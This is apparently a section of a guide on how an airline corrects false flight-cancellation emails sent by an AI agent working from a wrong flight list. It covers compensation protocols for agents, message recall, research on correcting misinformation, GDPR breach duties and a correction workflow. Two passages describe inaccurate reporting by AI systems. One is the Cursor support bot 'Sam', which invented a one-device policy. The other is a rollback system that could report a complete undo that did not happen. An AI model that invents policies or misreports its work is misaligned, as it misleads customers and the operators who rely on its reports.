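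People can't be rolled back at all. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues compare the outside world to a printer, which can't take back a character it has printed. This creates the output commit problem. Before a system releases anything to the outside world, it has to make sure that it can recover the state it was in at the time of release, whatever fails later. Before sending each notice, the airline must therefore save everything needed to reconstruct that state, which delays the notice slightly.

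Solving the output commit problem keeps a program consistent with what people have seen, but it doesn't make what they saw true.

### An email store with an undo function

Brown and Patterson (2003), in *Undo for Operators*, built an early system that dealt with people who had already seen the wrong thing. It was an email store that an administrator could return to an earlier state after a mistake, such as setting up a spam filter that discarded good mail. Recovery had three steps:

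1. Rewind: the administrator restores the whole server, including its operating system, from a saved copy.
2. Repair: the administrator fixes the problem, with no restriction on what to change.
3. Replay: the system repeats everything that users and outside senders have asked the server to do since the saved copy.

A separate program in front of the server recorded these requests, which were of 13 kinds, such as delivering a message or creating a folder. It recorded the requests instead of the server's changes because replaying those changes would have brought back the filter's mistakes.

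After a replay, messages that users had already read might be different or missing. The system compared what each user had originally seen with what the repaired server would show them, ignoring new messages and changes of order. For most other differences, it put a message in the user's mailbox with an apology and an explanation of what had changed and why. Users might also have acted on the old content, for example by deleting a message because of it. The design allowed the system to cancel such a deletion, inform the user and let them decide what to do.

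Brown and Patterson treated rejected mail differently because the sender was outside the system. When the server couldn't deliver a message, it immediately notified the sender that delivery had failed but it would keep trying, typically for four hours. If an administrator fixed the problem in that time, the replay delivered the message. After the final rejection went out, the system would not deliver the message even if it could, because the sender might already have responded in some other way.

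In a test with 10,000 simulated users at peak load, the undo system added a median of 0.48 seconds to each mail-reading session and 0.14 seconds to each delivery session. Its log needed an estimated 0.45 gigabytes a day for every 1,000 users, excluding the effect of a bug that more than doubled the log's size. Rewinding took almost ten minutes, mainly because of a workaround for the storage hardware. Replaying 30 minutes of activity took about 23 minutes, so a server at that load would have needed most of a day to replay a day's mail.

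Brown and Patterson had not yet tested the system with people. They believed users would accept changes to their mail if the changes came with an explanation, and pointed out that virus filters already replaced messages with explanatory notes. The system also covered only mail in the administrator's own store. They declined to tackle "unsending e-mail on the Internet", which is what the airline most wants to do.

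The airline can still use the idea of replaying a request. If it recorded the agent's task as "notify every passenger whose flight is cancelled", it could run that task again with corrected flight data and sending blocked, then compare the result with its list of 906 sent emails. Passengers who appear only on the sent list need a correction, and those who appear only in the new result still need a notice. If the airline also posts notices in its own app, it could replace each false one with an explanation, because it controls that store.

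### Conditions for sound compensation

Developers should define how to compensate for an action before they allow it. Gray suggests that each step, as it runs, should record the name of its compensation and the details needed to carry it out. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents by pairing tools. For example, it pairs a tool that books flights with one that cancels them, and records that the cancellation tool needs the confirmation reference from the booking tool. RAC looks for these pairs in the tools' definitions and then in the developer's settings. If it finds none, it asks a language model.

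If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it assumes the tool has no side effects. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, and the assumption would be badly wrong for an email tool. RAC could report a complete rollback while the confirmation was still in the customer's inbox. It would be safer to treat any tool without a known compensation as irreversible and hold its actions for approval.

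A compensation also has to be safe to repeat, because a program can crash while compensating and have to start again. Gray's solution is to keep a version number with each record, so the program can check whether it has already undone a change. Without this check, a customer might get the same refund twice. A correction notice needs its own idempotency key for the same reason.

The order of compensation matters when one action relied on the result of another. RAC uses its log to work out these dependencies and compensates for the dependent actions first. Chang and Geng record the conditions under which one step depends on another, so that a failure affects only the steps that relied on it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. If the airline had done this,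 an operator who found a wrong entry for one flight could have listed every email, text and hotel voucher that resulted from it. However, Gray reports that in an early database proposal that tracked dependencies this way, the dependency information grew exponentially.

Finally, a compensation has to allow for what others have done in the meantime. Suppose a flight has 12 free seats. The agent reserves one, other customers take three, and eight are left. If the agent's booking then fails, resetting the count to 12 would put three sold seats back on sale. Adding one to the current count gives nine, which is correct. Corrections to messages also have to allow for what the recipient has done. A passenger who believed a false cancellation notice may have cancelled the rest of the trip, including the return flight. A correction saying "your booking is unchanged" would then also be false, so the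 airline has to check the booking again before writing.

The 1990 paper *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* describes a range of correct compensations, from a plain undo to actions designed for one application. Correction notices are at the application-specific end of that range. No program can derive one by reversing the original email, so somebody has to decide what it should contain.

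Several recent agent designs treat compensation as a new action that needs its own permission. *Janus* (2026) describes two of them, and *Agent libOS* (2026) requires the same. The airline's corrections also need a new run number, because the gate refuses everything from run 41.

### When the compensation fails

Compensation can fail, for example if a hotel refuses a cancellation or a correction bounces. As a last resort, Gray has the program send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". Gray admits this may not seem satisfying, but the person at least has a record of what the program did and what still needs undoing.

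RAC also reports a failed compensation to the user, but in its published pseudocode the rollback ends at the first failure. If the hotel refused to cancel the room, RAC would leave the seat reserved as well. Stopping makes sense when the remaining compensations depend on the one that failed, but the system should still carry out any that don't.

The outcome of a compensation can also be unknown. Like AID-Guard, *Agent libOS* waits for evidence before repeating an action whose outcome is unknown. That is sensible for a refund, but too cautious for a correction notice. If the airline can't quickly find out whether the first notice went out, it should send it again, because a passenger who gets two corrections is only mildly annoyed, while one who gets none may miss a flight.

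Even a successful compensation shouldn't change the record of what happened. Chen and colleagues keep "compensated" separate from "aborted" in their recovery records. If the airline marked a corrected email as cancelled, it would lose track of a passenger who had received false information and might later ask for a refund.

### Compensation in agent systems

Agents can't be relied on to correct their own errors. Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs. An agent, tool or checker detected a problem in 31% of them, but no response removed the error.

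In SagaLLM, Chang and Geng add separate agents to check the work, because language models are poor at finding their own mistakes. They also record the model's reasoning at each step, which an ordinary saga does not do. They promise that a job will end either in a valid new state or in "a coherently compensated return to the original state". The second outcome is impossible for a job that includes an email, because the customer began with no messages about the trip and now has two.

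Perera and colleagues object that SagaLLM relies on a language model to write the plan's code, find each compensation and supply its inputs, and the model could get any of these wrong. RAC does the rollback in ordinary code and uses a model only for some decisions, such as finding a compensation that nobody has specified. Perera and colleagues report that, on complex problems, RAC was at least 1.5 to 8 times better than recovery led by a language model, in both time and the amount of text the model had to process. These results measure efficiency and don't show whether customers were left with correct information.

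RAC also reports what it has undone to the remaining agents. Suppose one agent changes a customer's flight and hotel, and another charges a fee for the changes. If the hotel change fails, RAC reverses the flight change and reports the reversal, so the second agent can avoid charging the fee.

In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) promise less than Chang and Geng do. If a job fails, their system rolls back or compensates for "recoverable effects", which don't include an email someone has read.

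### Acting first and apologising later

In *Building on Quicksand*, Helland and Campbell (2009) argue that large systems have to act before they have all the facts. A company may keep copies of its data in several places, and making every copy agree before each action would be too slow. Each part of the system therefore guesses, based on what it has recorded so far. When a guess is wrong, the company apologises, either through software written for that kind of mistake or by passing the problem to a person.

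Helland and Campbell point out that even a business with perfect data would sometimes have to apologize. A shop may promise its last copy of a book to just one customer, and then a forklift may run over the book in the warehouse. They also recommend guessing only in some cases. In their examples, a bank clears a cheque for less than $10,000 using local information but checks larger ones with every copy of its records. A shop can guess whether it has a *Harry Potter* book in stock, but not whether it still has its only Gutenberg Bible.

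Designers of gated systems reply that an apology can't repair some mistakes. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* favors prevention over compensation for both disclosures and messages. If an agent emails one passenger's medical details to another, the second passenger still knows them after an apology. In Mohammadi and colleagues' tests, most of the invalid emails were also sent when the system relied on compensation alone.

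The two positions suit different messages:

| Message | What happens if it is wrong | Better approach |
|---|---|---|
| A newsletter with an event listing | A correction usually arrives in time | Send it, and correct it if necessary |
| An offer of a seat that has just been sold | The airline can offer another seat or money | Send it, and make good the loss |
| An urgent gate change | Passengers walk to the wrong gate, but a late notice could make them miss the flight | Send it at once, and correct it quickly |
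| A notice that tomorrow's flight is cancelled | Passengers may buy another ticket before the correction arrives | Check it before sending |
| One passenger's private details | The wrong person has read them | Hold it until someone confirms the recipient |

Helland and Campbell's approach also depends on mistakes being rare enough for the business to absorb. The bank in their example occasionally clears a cheque that it should have bounced, but one such mistake doesn't make the next more likely. An agent working from a bad list repeats the same mistake for passenger after passenger, and the people who handle apologies get hundreds of cases at once. The airline could adapt the bank's $10,000 rule for large cheques by letting its agent send a single cancellation notice on the information it has, but checking a batch of 6,000 against a second source first.

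## Correcting messages that people have already received

Of the 906 emails that the mail provider accepted, 91 were true and 815 were false. Fifteen of the false ones bounced, so 800 passengers may wrongly believe that their flights are cancelled. The airline could write to them about the mistake. It can't remove the false emails from their inboxes, because ordinary email gives an outside sender no way to do that, and removal would help only passengers who hadn't read the email yet.

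### Recall and deletion

Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, can delete a sent message from recipients' mailboxes. According to Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023), the sender opens the message in the Sent folder and chooses to recall it. Exchange then deletes the copies on Microsoft's servers, even if recipients have read them or moved them to another folder. Microsoft reports an average success rate of over 90%, compared with 40% for an older version that worked only if recipients had Outlook open.

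For years, recall worked only within one organisation. Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) describes an extension to messages between organisations, which works only if the receiving organisation switches the feature on and lists the sender as trusted. On 18 August, Microsoft (2026) described the feature as rolling out. A company that books staff travel with the airline might agree to list it as trusted. But Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) notes that a sender cannot recall messages delivered outside Microsoft 365, for example to Gmail. The airline also sent its notices through a mail provider, so there is probably no copy in an Exchange Sent folder to recall.

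Even a successful recall can leave copies behind. Exchange does not remove messages that a recipient has forwarded by hand, and a mailbox under a legal hold keeps the recalled message for later searches.

Slack, a workplace chat service, lets desktop users take back a message within 15 seconds if they stay in the conversation and haven't typed anything else. After that, according to Slack's *Edit or delete messages*, members can by default edit or delete their own messages, but nobody can delete messages in bulk. If an agent has posted the same error in 40 channels, somebody has to find and delete all 40 posts, or delete the channels with everything in them. Deleted messages may survive in an outside archive that a company keeps for legal searches, according to Salesforce's *Manage data retention*. Editing the post is often better than deleting it, because people who come back to the channel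 find the correction where they saw the error.

The messaging app Signal lets a sender delete a message for everyone in a chat within 24 hours, but Signal's *Delete for everyone* calls this a "best effort" and notes that replies quoting the message remain. WhatsApp allows two days and leaves a note that someone deleted a message, according to Which?'s *WhatsApp tips and tricks*. A company's agent may not have the same option as an app user. MyOperator, which sells business messaging software, tells customers in its help page *Can I delete or edit WhatsApp messages sent through Heyo?* that WhatsApp's platform for businesses doesn't permit deleting or editing delivered messages, and advises them to send a correction.

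Text messages are the hardest to take back. Twilio's *30409*, which explains an error code, says customers can cancel a text only while it is still scheduled, and otherwise suggests creating a new message. Huawei Cloud's *Can I Cancel the Sending of an SMS?* says much the same about its own service. But with RCS, a newer standard for phone messages, a business can revoke a message that has not yet reached the phone, according to Google's *Revoke messages*. This would help with a passenger whose phone is off.

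| Service | Time limit for removing a sent message | Outside the sender's organisation | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange Online | 365 days by default; administrators can choose from 5 minutes to 10 years | Only if the recipient's organisation uses Exchange Online and trusts the sender | Forwarded copies and legal holds |
| Slack | 15 seconds to unsend; no general limit given for deletion | No separate rule given, so companies should test it | Copies in outside archives |
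| Signal | 24 hours | Yes, for everyone in the chat | Quoted replies |
| SMS through Twilio | None after the scheduled stage | No | The whole message |

None of these features can make a passenger forget an email or return a ticket they bought because of it. Recall can also make the confusion worse. Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024) reports that silent deletion puzzled people who had already read a message, so administrators can now have Exchange notify either all recipients or only those who had read it, though this is off by default. If an employee reads that tomorrow's flight is cancelled and the email then vanishes, they still believe the flight is cancelled but can no longer check what the email said. Anyone who may have read a recalled message therefore needs a correction too.

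### How well corrections work

People often continue to rely on false information after it has been corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* describes this effect in memory, reasoning and decisions. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes how researchers usually measure it. Participants read a series of reports about an event such as a warehouse fire. An early report blames carelessly stored flammable liquids, and a later one tells some participants that this was wrong. When researchers then ask what could have caused the explosions, people who read the correction still tend to mention flammable materials, even though they remember the details of the story. They do so less than people who got no correction, but often more than people who never read the false report.

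The influence that misinformation still has after a correction is small on average. *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found a correlation of −0.05, which accounts for 0.25% of the variation between people. A correlation of zero would mean that corrections had removed the effect completely.

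But corrections may work less well outside the laboratory. Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, analysed 65 attempts to correct misinformation and found a moderate effect on belief, with a correlation of 0.35. The correlation was 0.48 for false claims researchers had invented, but only 0.14 for those already circulating. A false flight notice falls somewhere between the two. It is a real message with real consequences, but passengers have believed it only briefly and have no political attachment to it.

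A 2023 meta-analysis by Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín produced a much more pessimistic result. It concluded that attempts to debunk false claims about science were, on average, unsuccessful. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, object that this conclusion came from averaging how much corrections lower a false belief with how much of the belief remains. For example, passengers might rate how sure they are that their flight is cancelled, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their average answer is 10 before a false notice, 90 after it and 50 after the correction. The correction has lowered the belief by 40 points, but the belief is still 40 points higher than before the false notice. If a researcher counts the reduction as +40 and the remaining increase as −40, the average is zero and the correction appears to have done nothing.

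Chan and Albarracin (2025), in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, defend the average as a measure of whether corrections eliminate a false belief. They combined the measures partly because only 28% of the experiments reported both. But they agree that corrections help, and estimate the effect of the correction alone at 0.39 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.50). Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, reanalysed the data and also found that people corrected their beliefs only partly, but warns against citing any of these averages because the studies behind them are so different. The airline can therefore more safely rely on the direction of the effect than on its size.

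#### What makes a correction better

Walter and Tukachinsky found that corrections worked better when they were coherent and came from the source of the original error. They worked less well when people had seen the false claim several times, when the claim came from a credible source, or when the correction was delayed. The airline's false notice is harder to correct because the airline is a credible source, but a correction from the airline itself has an advantage over one from a travel website.

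Speed also matters because passengers act on what they believe. By the time the airline is ready to send a correction, 60 of the 800 have rebooked. If they rebooked at a steady rate, the airline could have roughly halved that number by being ready in half the time.

The airline's correction should identify the email that was wrong. *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* reports in its title that reminding people of the false claim helps. It also notes that studies have failed to replicate an effect that some writers on misinformation used to worry about, in which repeating a false claim to correct it makes the claim more familiar and so more believable. If the correction says only "Please disregard our earlier message", someone who has had three messages from the airline that day may not know which one to disregard.

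The order of the facts seems to matter less. A popular format called the "truth sandwich" puts the false claim between two statements of the truth. *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* compared it with a format that began with the false claim, in two experiments with 1,046 participants. Both formats were highly effective, and neither was better, either immediately or after two weeks. It still makes sense for the airline to begin with the fact that the flight is running, because the experiments dealt with false claims about cancer, and passengers reading email on a phone may see only the subject and first line.

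The effect of a correction can fade. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (2026) found that simple follow-up reminders made corrections last longer. If the flight is two weeks away, the airline can repeat the correction in the invitation to check in.

A general warning that AI wrote a message cannot replace a correction. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports an experiment in which false information influenced people's reasoning whether they thought it came from AI or a person, with no significant difference between the two. Discrediting the AI source in advance did not significantly reduce that influence, but debunking the false information did. Adding "AI can make mistakes" to the bottom of every notice would probably have done little to help the 800 passengers.

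Continued influence may not apply to every kind of error. *Did he or didn't he?* tested whether a retracted accusation still affected what people thought of someone. One experiment found a small effect and two found none. Nearly all of this research measures what people believe after reading a correction, but the airline's larger problem may be passengers who never open the correction.

### Deciding who needs which message

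The airline starts with the record of what each worker sent, not the original passenger list or the agent's account of its work. One employee should be responsible for the list of 906 recipients and save a copy before anyone edits it. If the agent also posted in group chats or passed the error to another agent, the list should include the people who saw those messages.

The employee then compares each notice with a reliable source of flight data and checks whether the passenger's booking has changed since the first false email. The results are:

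| Passengers | Number | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Received a true notice | 91 | No correction, only the usual help with a cancelled flight |
| False notice bounced | 15 | No correction, unless the error reached them another way |
| Received a false notice and haven't rebooked | 740 | A correction |
| Received a false notice and have rebooked | 60 | A correction and a remedy |
| No notice sent, flight really cancelled | 509 | A first notice, from the corrected run |
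| No notice sent, flight running | 4,585 | Nothing |

Asking all 6,000 passengers to ignore any cancellation notice would be the fastest response, but it would mislead the 600 whose flights really are cancelled, and some of them would go to the airport. Another 4,585 would learn of a problem that never affected them, and some would phone about it. Sending the message only to the 906 people who received a notice would still mislead the 91 whose notices were true.

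The airline's records show who accepted a refund or changed to another of its flights, but not who bought a ticket from a competitor, cancelled a hotel or told a relative not to come to the airport. The airline should therefore use the correction to ask passengers whether they have changed their plans, and staff should move anyone who has from the correction group to the remedy group.

#### Remedies

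A correction alone could make matters worse for the 60 passengers who have rebooked. Passengers who took a refund no longer have a seat on the original flight, so telling them it is running would be accurate but wouldn't help them, and those who bought another ticket may now have two. An employee with authority to spend money should review each case and offer a choice, such as restoring the old booking or keeping the new one, with the airline paying the difference. The airline should hold seats on the original flights until these passengers answer, so that it doesn't sell those seats to someone else.

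Companies should not rely on correct information elsewhere to make up for a false message, as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that customers could apply for a bereavement discount after they had travelled. The airline argued that the chatbot's reply had linked to a page with the correct rule. A tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay compensation, and saw no reason why Moffatt should have known that one part of the website was accurate and another was not. The decision concerned a small claim and does not bind courts elsewhere, but by the same reasoning, an airline that had emailed a false cancellation could hardly blame a passenger for not checking the flight on its website.

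#### When to say nothing

Some corrections are better left unsent. A correction tells people who missed the original error that there was one. It also takes attention from other messages, and after several corrections in a day, recipients may not know which one to believe. If an agent emails a customer the wrong opening hours for a day that has already passed, a correction won't help anyone. If it posts an error in a channel and deletes it seconds later, before anyone sees it, a notice to the whole channel would tell members about an error they never saw.

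The argument for silence is stronger for people who never saw the false message than for people who did. If people saw it, the fear that a correction will make the error more familiar is a poor reason for silence, since the evidence for that danger has not held up. The company also needs evidence that nobody saw the message. An unopened email is not enough, because many phones show the first lines before the email is opened.

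If the company can't tell whether someone saw a message, it should compare the harm from an unnecessary correction, which might confuse a passenger for a minute, with the harm from a missing one, which might make them miss a holiday. It should not count its own embarrassment. A wrong full stop in a newsletter doesn't justify writing to 10,000 people, but a wrong dose in a message to one patient justifies an immediate phone call.

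The airline should still keep an internal record of the 15 bounced emails and why it sent no correction. It should also follow up on the bounces, because these passengers have no working email address on file and would miss a genuine cancellation notice.

### When a message discloses personal data

A false notice sent to the right passenger usually doesn't reveal their details to anyone else. But if the agent had mixed up its records and sent each passenger someone else's name, itinerary and passport number, the airline would also have to notify the people whose details it had disclosed.

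The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats an accidental disclosure of this kind as a personal data breach. Under Article 33, the company responsible for the data must tell the data protection regulator without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. It doesn't have to report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. The report must describe what happened, roughly how many people and records the breach affects, the likely consequences, and what the company has done about it. A company that doesn't yet know all this can report in stages. It must also keep its own record of every breach, including those it doesn't report. If the mail provider handles data on the airline's behalf, it must tell the airline without undue delay when it discovers a breach.

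Article 34 covers the people whose data was involved. If the breach is likely to put them at high risk, the company must tell them without undue delay, in clear and plain language. There are three exceptions:

- The data was unintelligible to whoever received it, for example because of encryption.
- The company has since taken steps that make the high risk unlikely to arise.
- Contacting each person would take disproportionate effort, in which case the company must make a public announcement or do something equally effective.

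A quick recall could help with the second exception, but only if there is good reason to think that nobody read or copied the message. A notice that the recall succeeded is not enough by itself.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed requiring reports to the regulator only for high-risk breaches and extending the deadline to 96 hours. When a company prepares its procedure, it should check which version of the rules applies, because it will have little time to do so during an incident.

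The airline should ask the person who received someone else's details to delete them and not pass them on. It should tell the person whose details were sent to the wrong person what the recipient may have seen and how to protect themselves, for example by replacing a document or watching for fraud. Neither message should repeat the details, because the airline could disclose them a second time.

### Writing and approving the notice

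Someone who knows the facts should write the correction, and a different person should approve it. For the airline, a member of the operations team could confirm which flights are running, a customer service manager could write the text, and a senior manager on duty could approve it. A lawyer should see any promise of compensation or any notice about personal data, but a plain statement that a flight is running should not wait until a lawyer is available. To avoid a delay like the one in Hawaii, the airline should name the writer, the approver and their deputies in advance and keep a draft ready.

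A correction to one of the 740 passengers could read:

> **Your flight tomorrow is running**
>
> Your flight to Lisbon tomorrow will leave at 2:20 p.m. as planned, and your booking is still valid. The email we sent you this morning saying it was cancelled was wrong, because our system had used an incorrect list of flights. You can check this in our app or at any of our airport desks. If you have already changed your plans because of our email, please reply to this message before you buy or cancel anything else, and a member of our staff will help you.

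The subject line contains the most important fact, for passengers who read nothing else. In the first paragraph, the airline identifies the false email, admits the mistake and gives the correct information. In the second, it explains how to check the notice without following a link, because two contradictory emails on the same day can look like a scam. It also asks passengers not to make further changes until it has helped them.

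The manager should approve the template, the recipient list and the rule for filling in the flight details, not each of the 740 emails. An ordinary program can then fill in each passenger's flight from the checked data. It should leave out anyone for whom the sentence "your booking is still valid" is no longer true.

The stopped agent should not write and send the correction unchecked. It may still be using the same incorrect list, so even if it follows an instruction to "apologise to everyone whose flight is running", it could contact the wrong people. It could also word the correction differently for each passenger, or promise refunds that nobody has approved. If an attacker caused the original messages, letting the agent send again would give the attacker another chance. The agent can still suggest wording or sort replies by topic if it has no permission to send and an employee checks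 the result.

A case from April 2025 shows how a correction from a person can work, and how far an error can spread before it. Cursor, an AI code editor, had begun logging some users out when they switched between computers. One user emailed the company's support address and received a reply, signed "Sam", saying that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. Sam was an AI system, and the policy didn't exist. The user posted the reply online, where other customers complained and some said they were cancelling.

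Michael Truell, one of Cursor's founders, replied in public that there was no such policy and that customers were free to use several machines. He apologised, said the user had received a refund, and blamed the false answer on an AI support bot and the logouts on a change meant to improve security. Cursor also began labelling AI replies in its support email. The bot had emailed only a small number of people, but the error had spread through public discussion, so a correction sent only to the original recipients would have missed most of the people who believed it.

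### Sending the corrections and closing each case

The workers can send 740 emails in under two minutes at their earlier rate of 7.2 a second, so the airline has time for a check at the start. It first sends the correction to a few of its own staff to make sure it arrives and looks right on a phone. An employee then compares each of the first 20 passenger emails, in order of departure, with the flight schedule before the airline sends them. If no one reports a problem within ten minutes, the workers send the remaining 720, which takes another 100 seconds.

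Passengers whose flights leave in the next few hours shouldn't have to wait for the test batch to finish or depend on email. Staff should call them while that batch is going out, and text those who don't answer.

The airline also needs a way to stop the corrections. If the first 20 give the wrong departure time, an operator must be able to hold the other 720, and staff must then contact the 20 people who have received two false messages.

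For each passenger, the airline should record whether the correction is:

- accepted by the mail provider,
- returned as undeliverable,
- answered by the passenger, or
- confirmed by something the passenger has done, such as checking in for the flight.

When the provider accepts the correction, the airline knows only that it was sent. A passenger who checks in almost certainly knows that the flight is running, so check-in is better evidence than a report that someone opened the email. The airline can set a deadline, perhaps a day before departure, and then text or call everyone who has neither checked in nor replied. For a flight that leaves sooner, the deadline has to be earlier.

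Because mail servers keep retrying delivery, some passengers may get the false notice after the correction and assume it is the latest update. The airline should check the provider's delivery log for late deliveries and send those passengers the correction again. Bounces can also arrive late because of retries, so the count of 15 may rise while the corrections are going out.

Replies need to reach people who can act on them. Nobody may read replies sent to the stopped agent's inbox, and another automated agent may not have information about the error. Even if only one in ten of the 740 passengers replies, staff will have 74 messages to answer, on top of the 60 remedy cases. A short shared note listing the facts and approved remedies helps staff give every passenger the same answer.

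An employee can close a correction case once the passenger confirms they know the flight is running, checks in, or flies. If the flight leaves before the airline reaches the passenger, the employee should mark the case "not reached" rather than "corrected", because that passenger may later ask for compensation. A remedy case stays open until the passenger has the booking they chose and any money the airline owes them. For someone who bought a ticket from a competitor, this could take weeks, long after the last of the 740 corrections has arrived.
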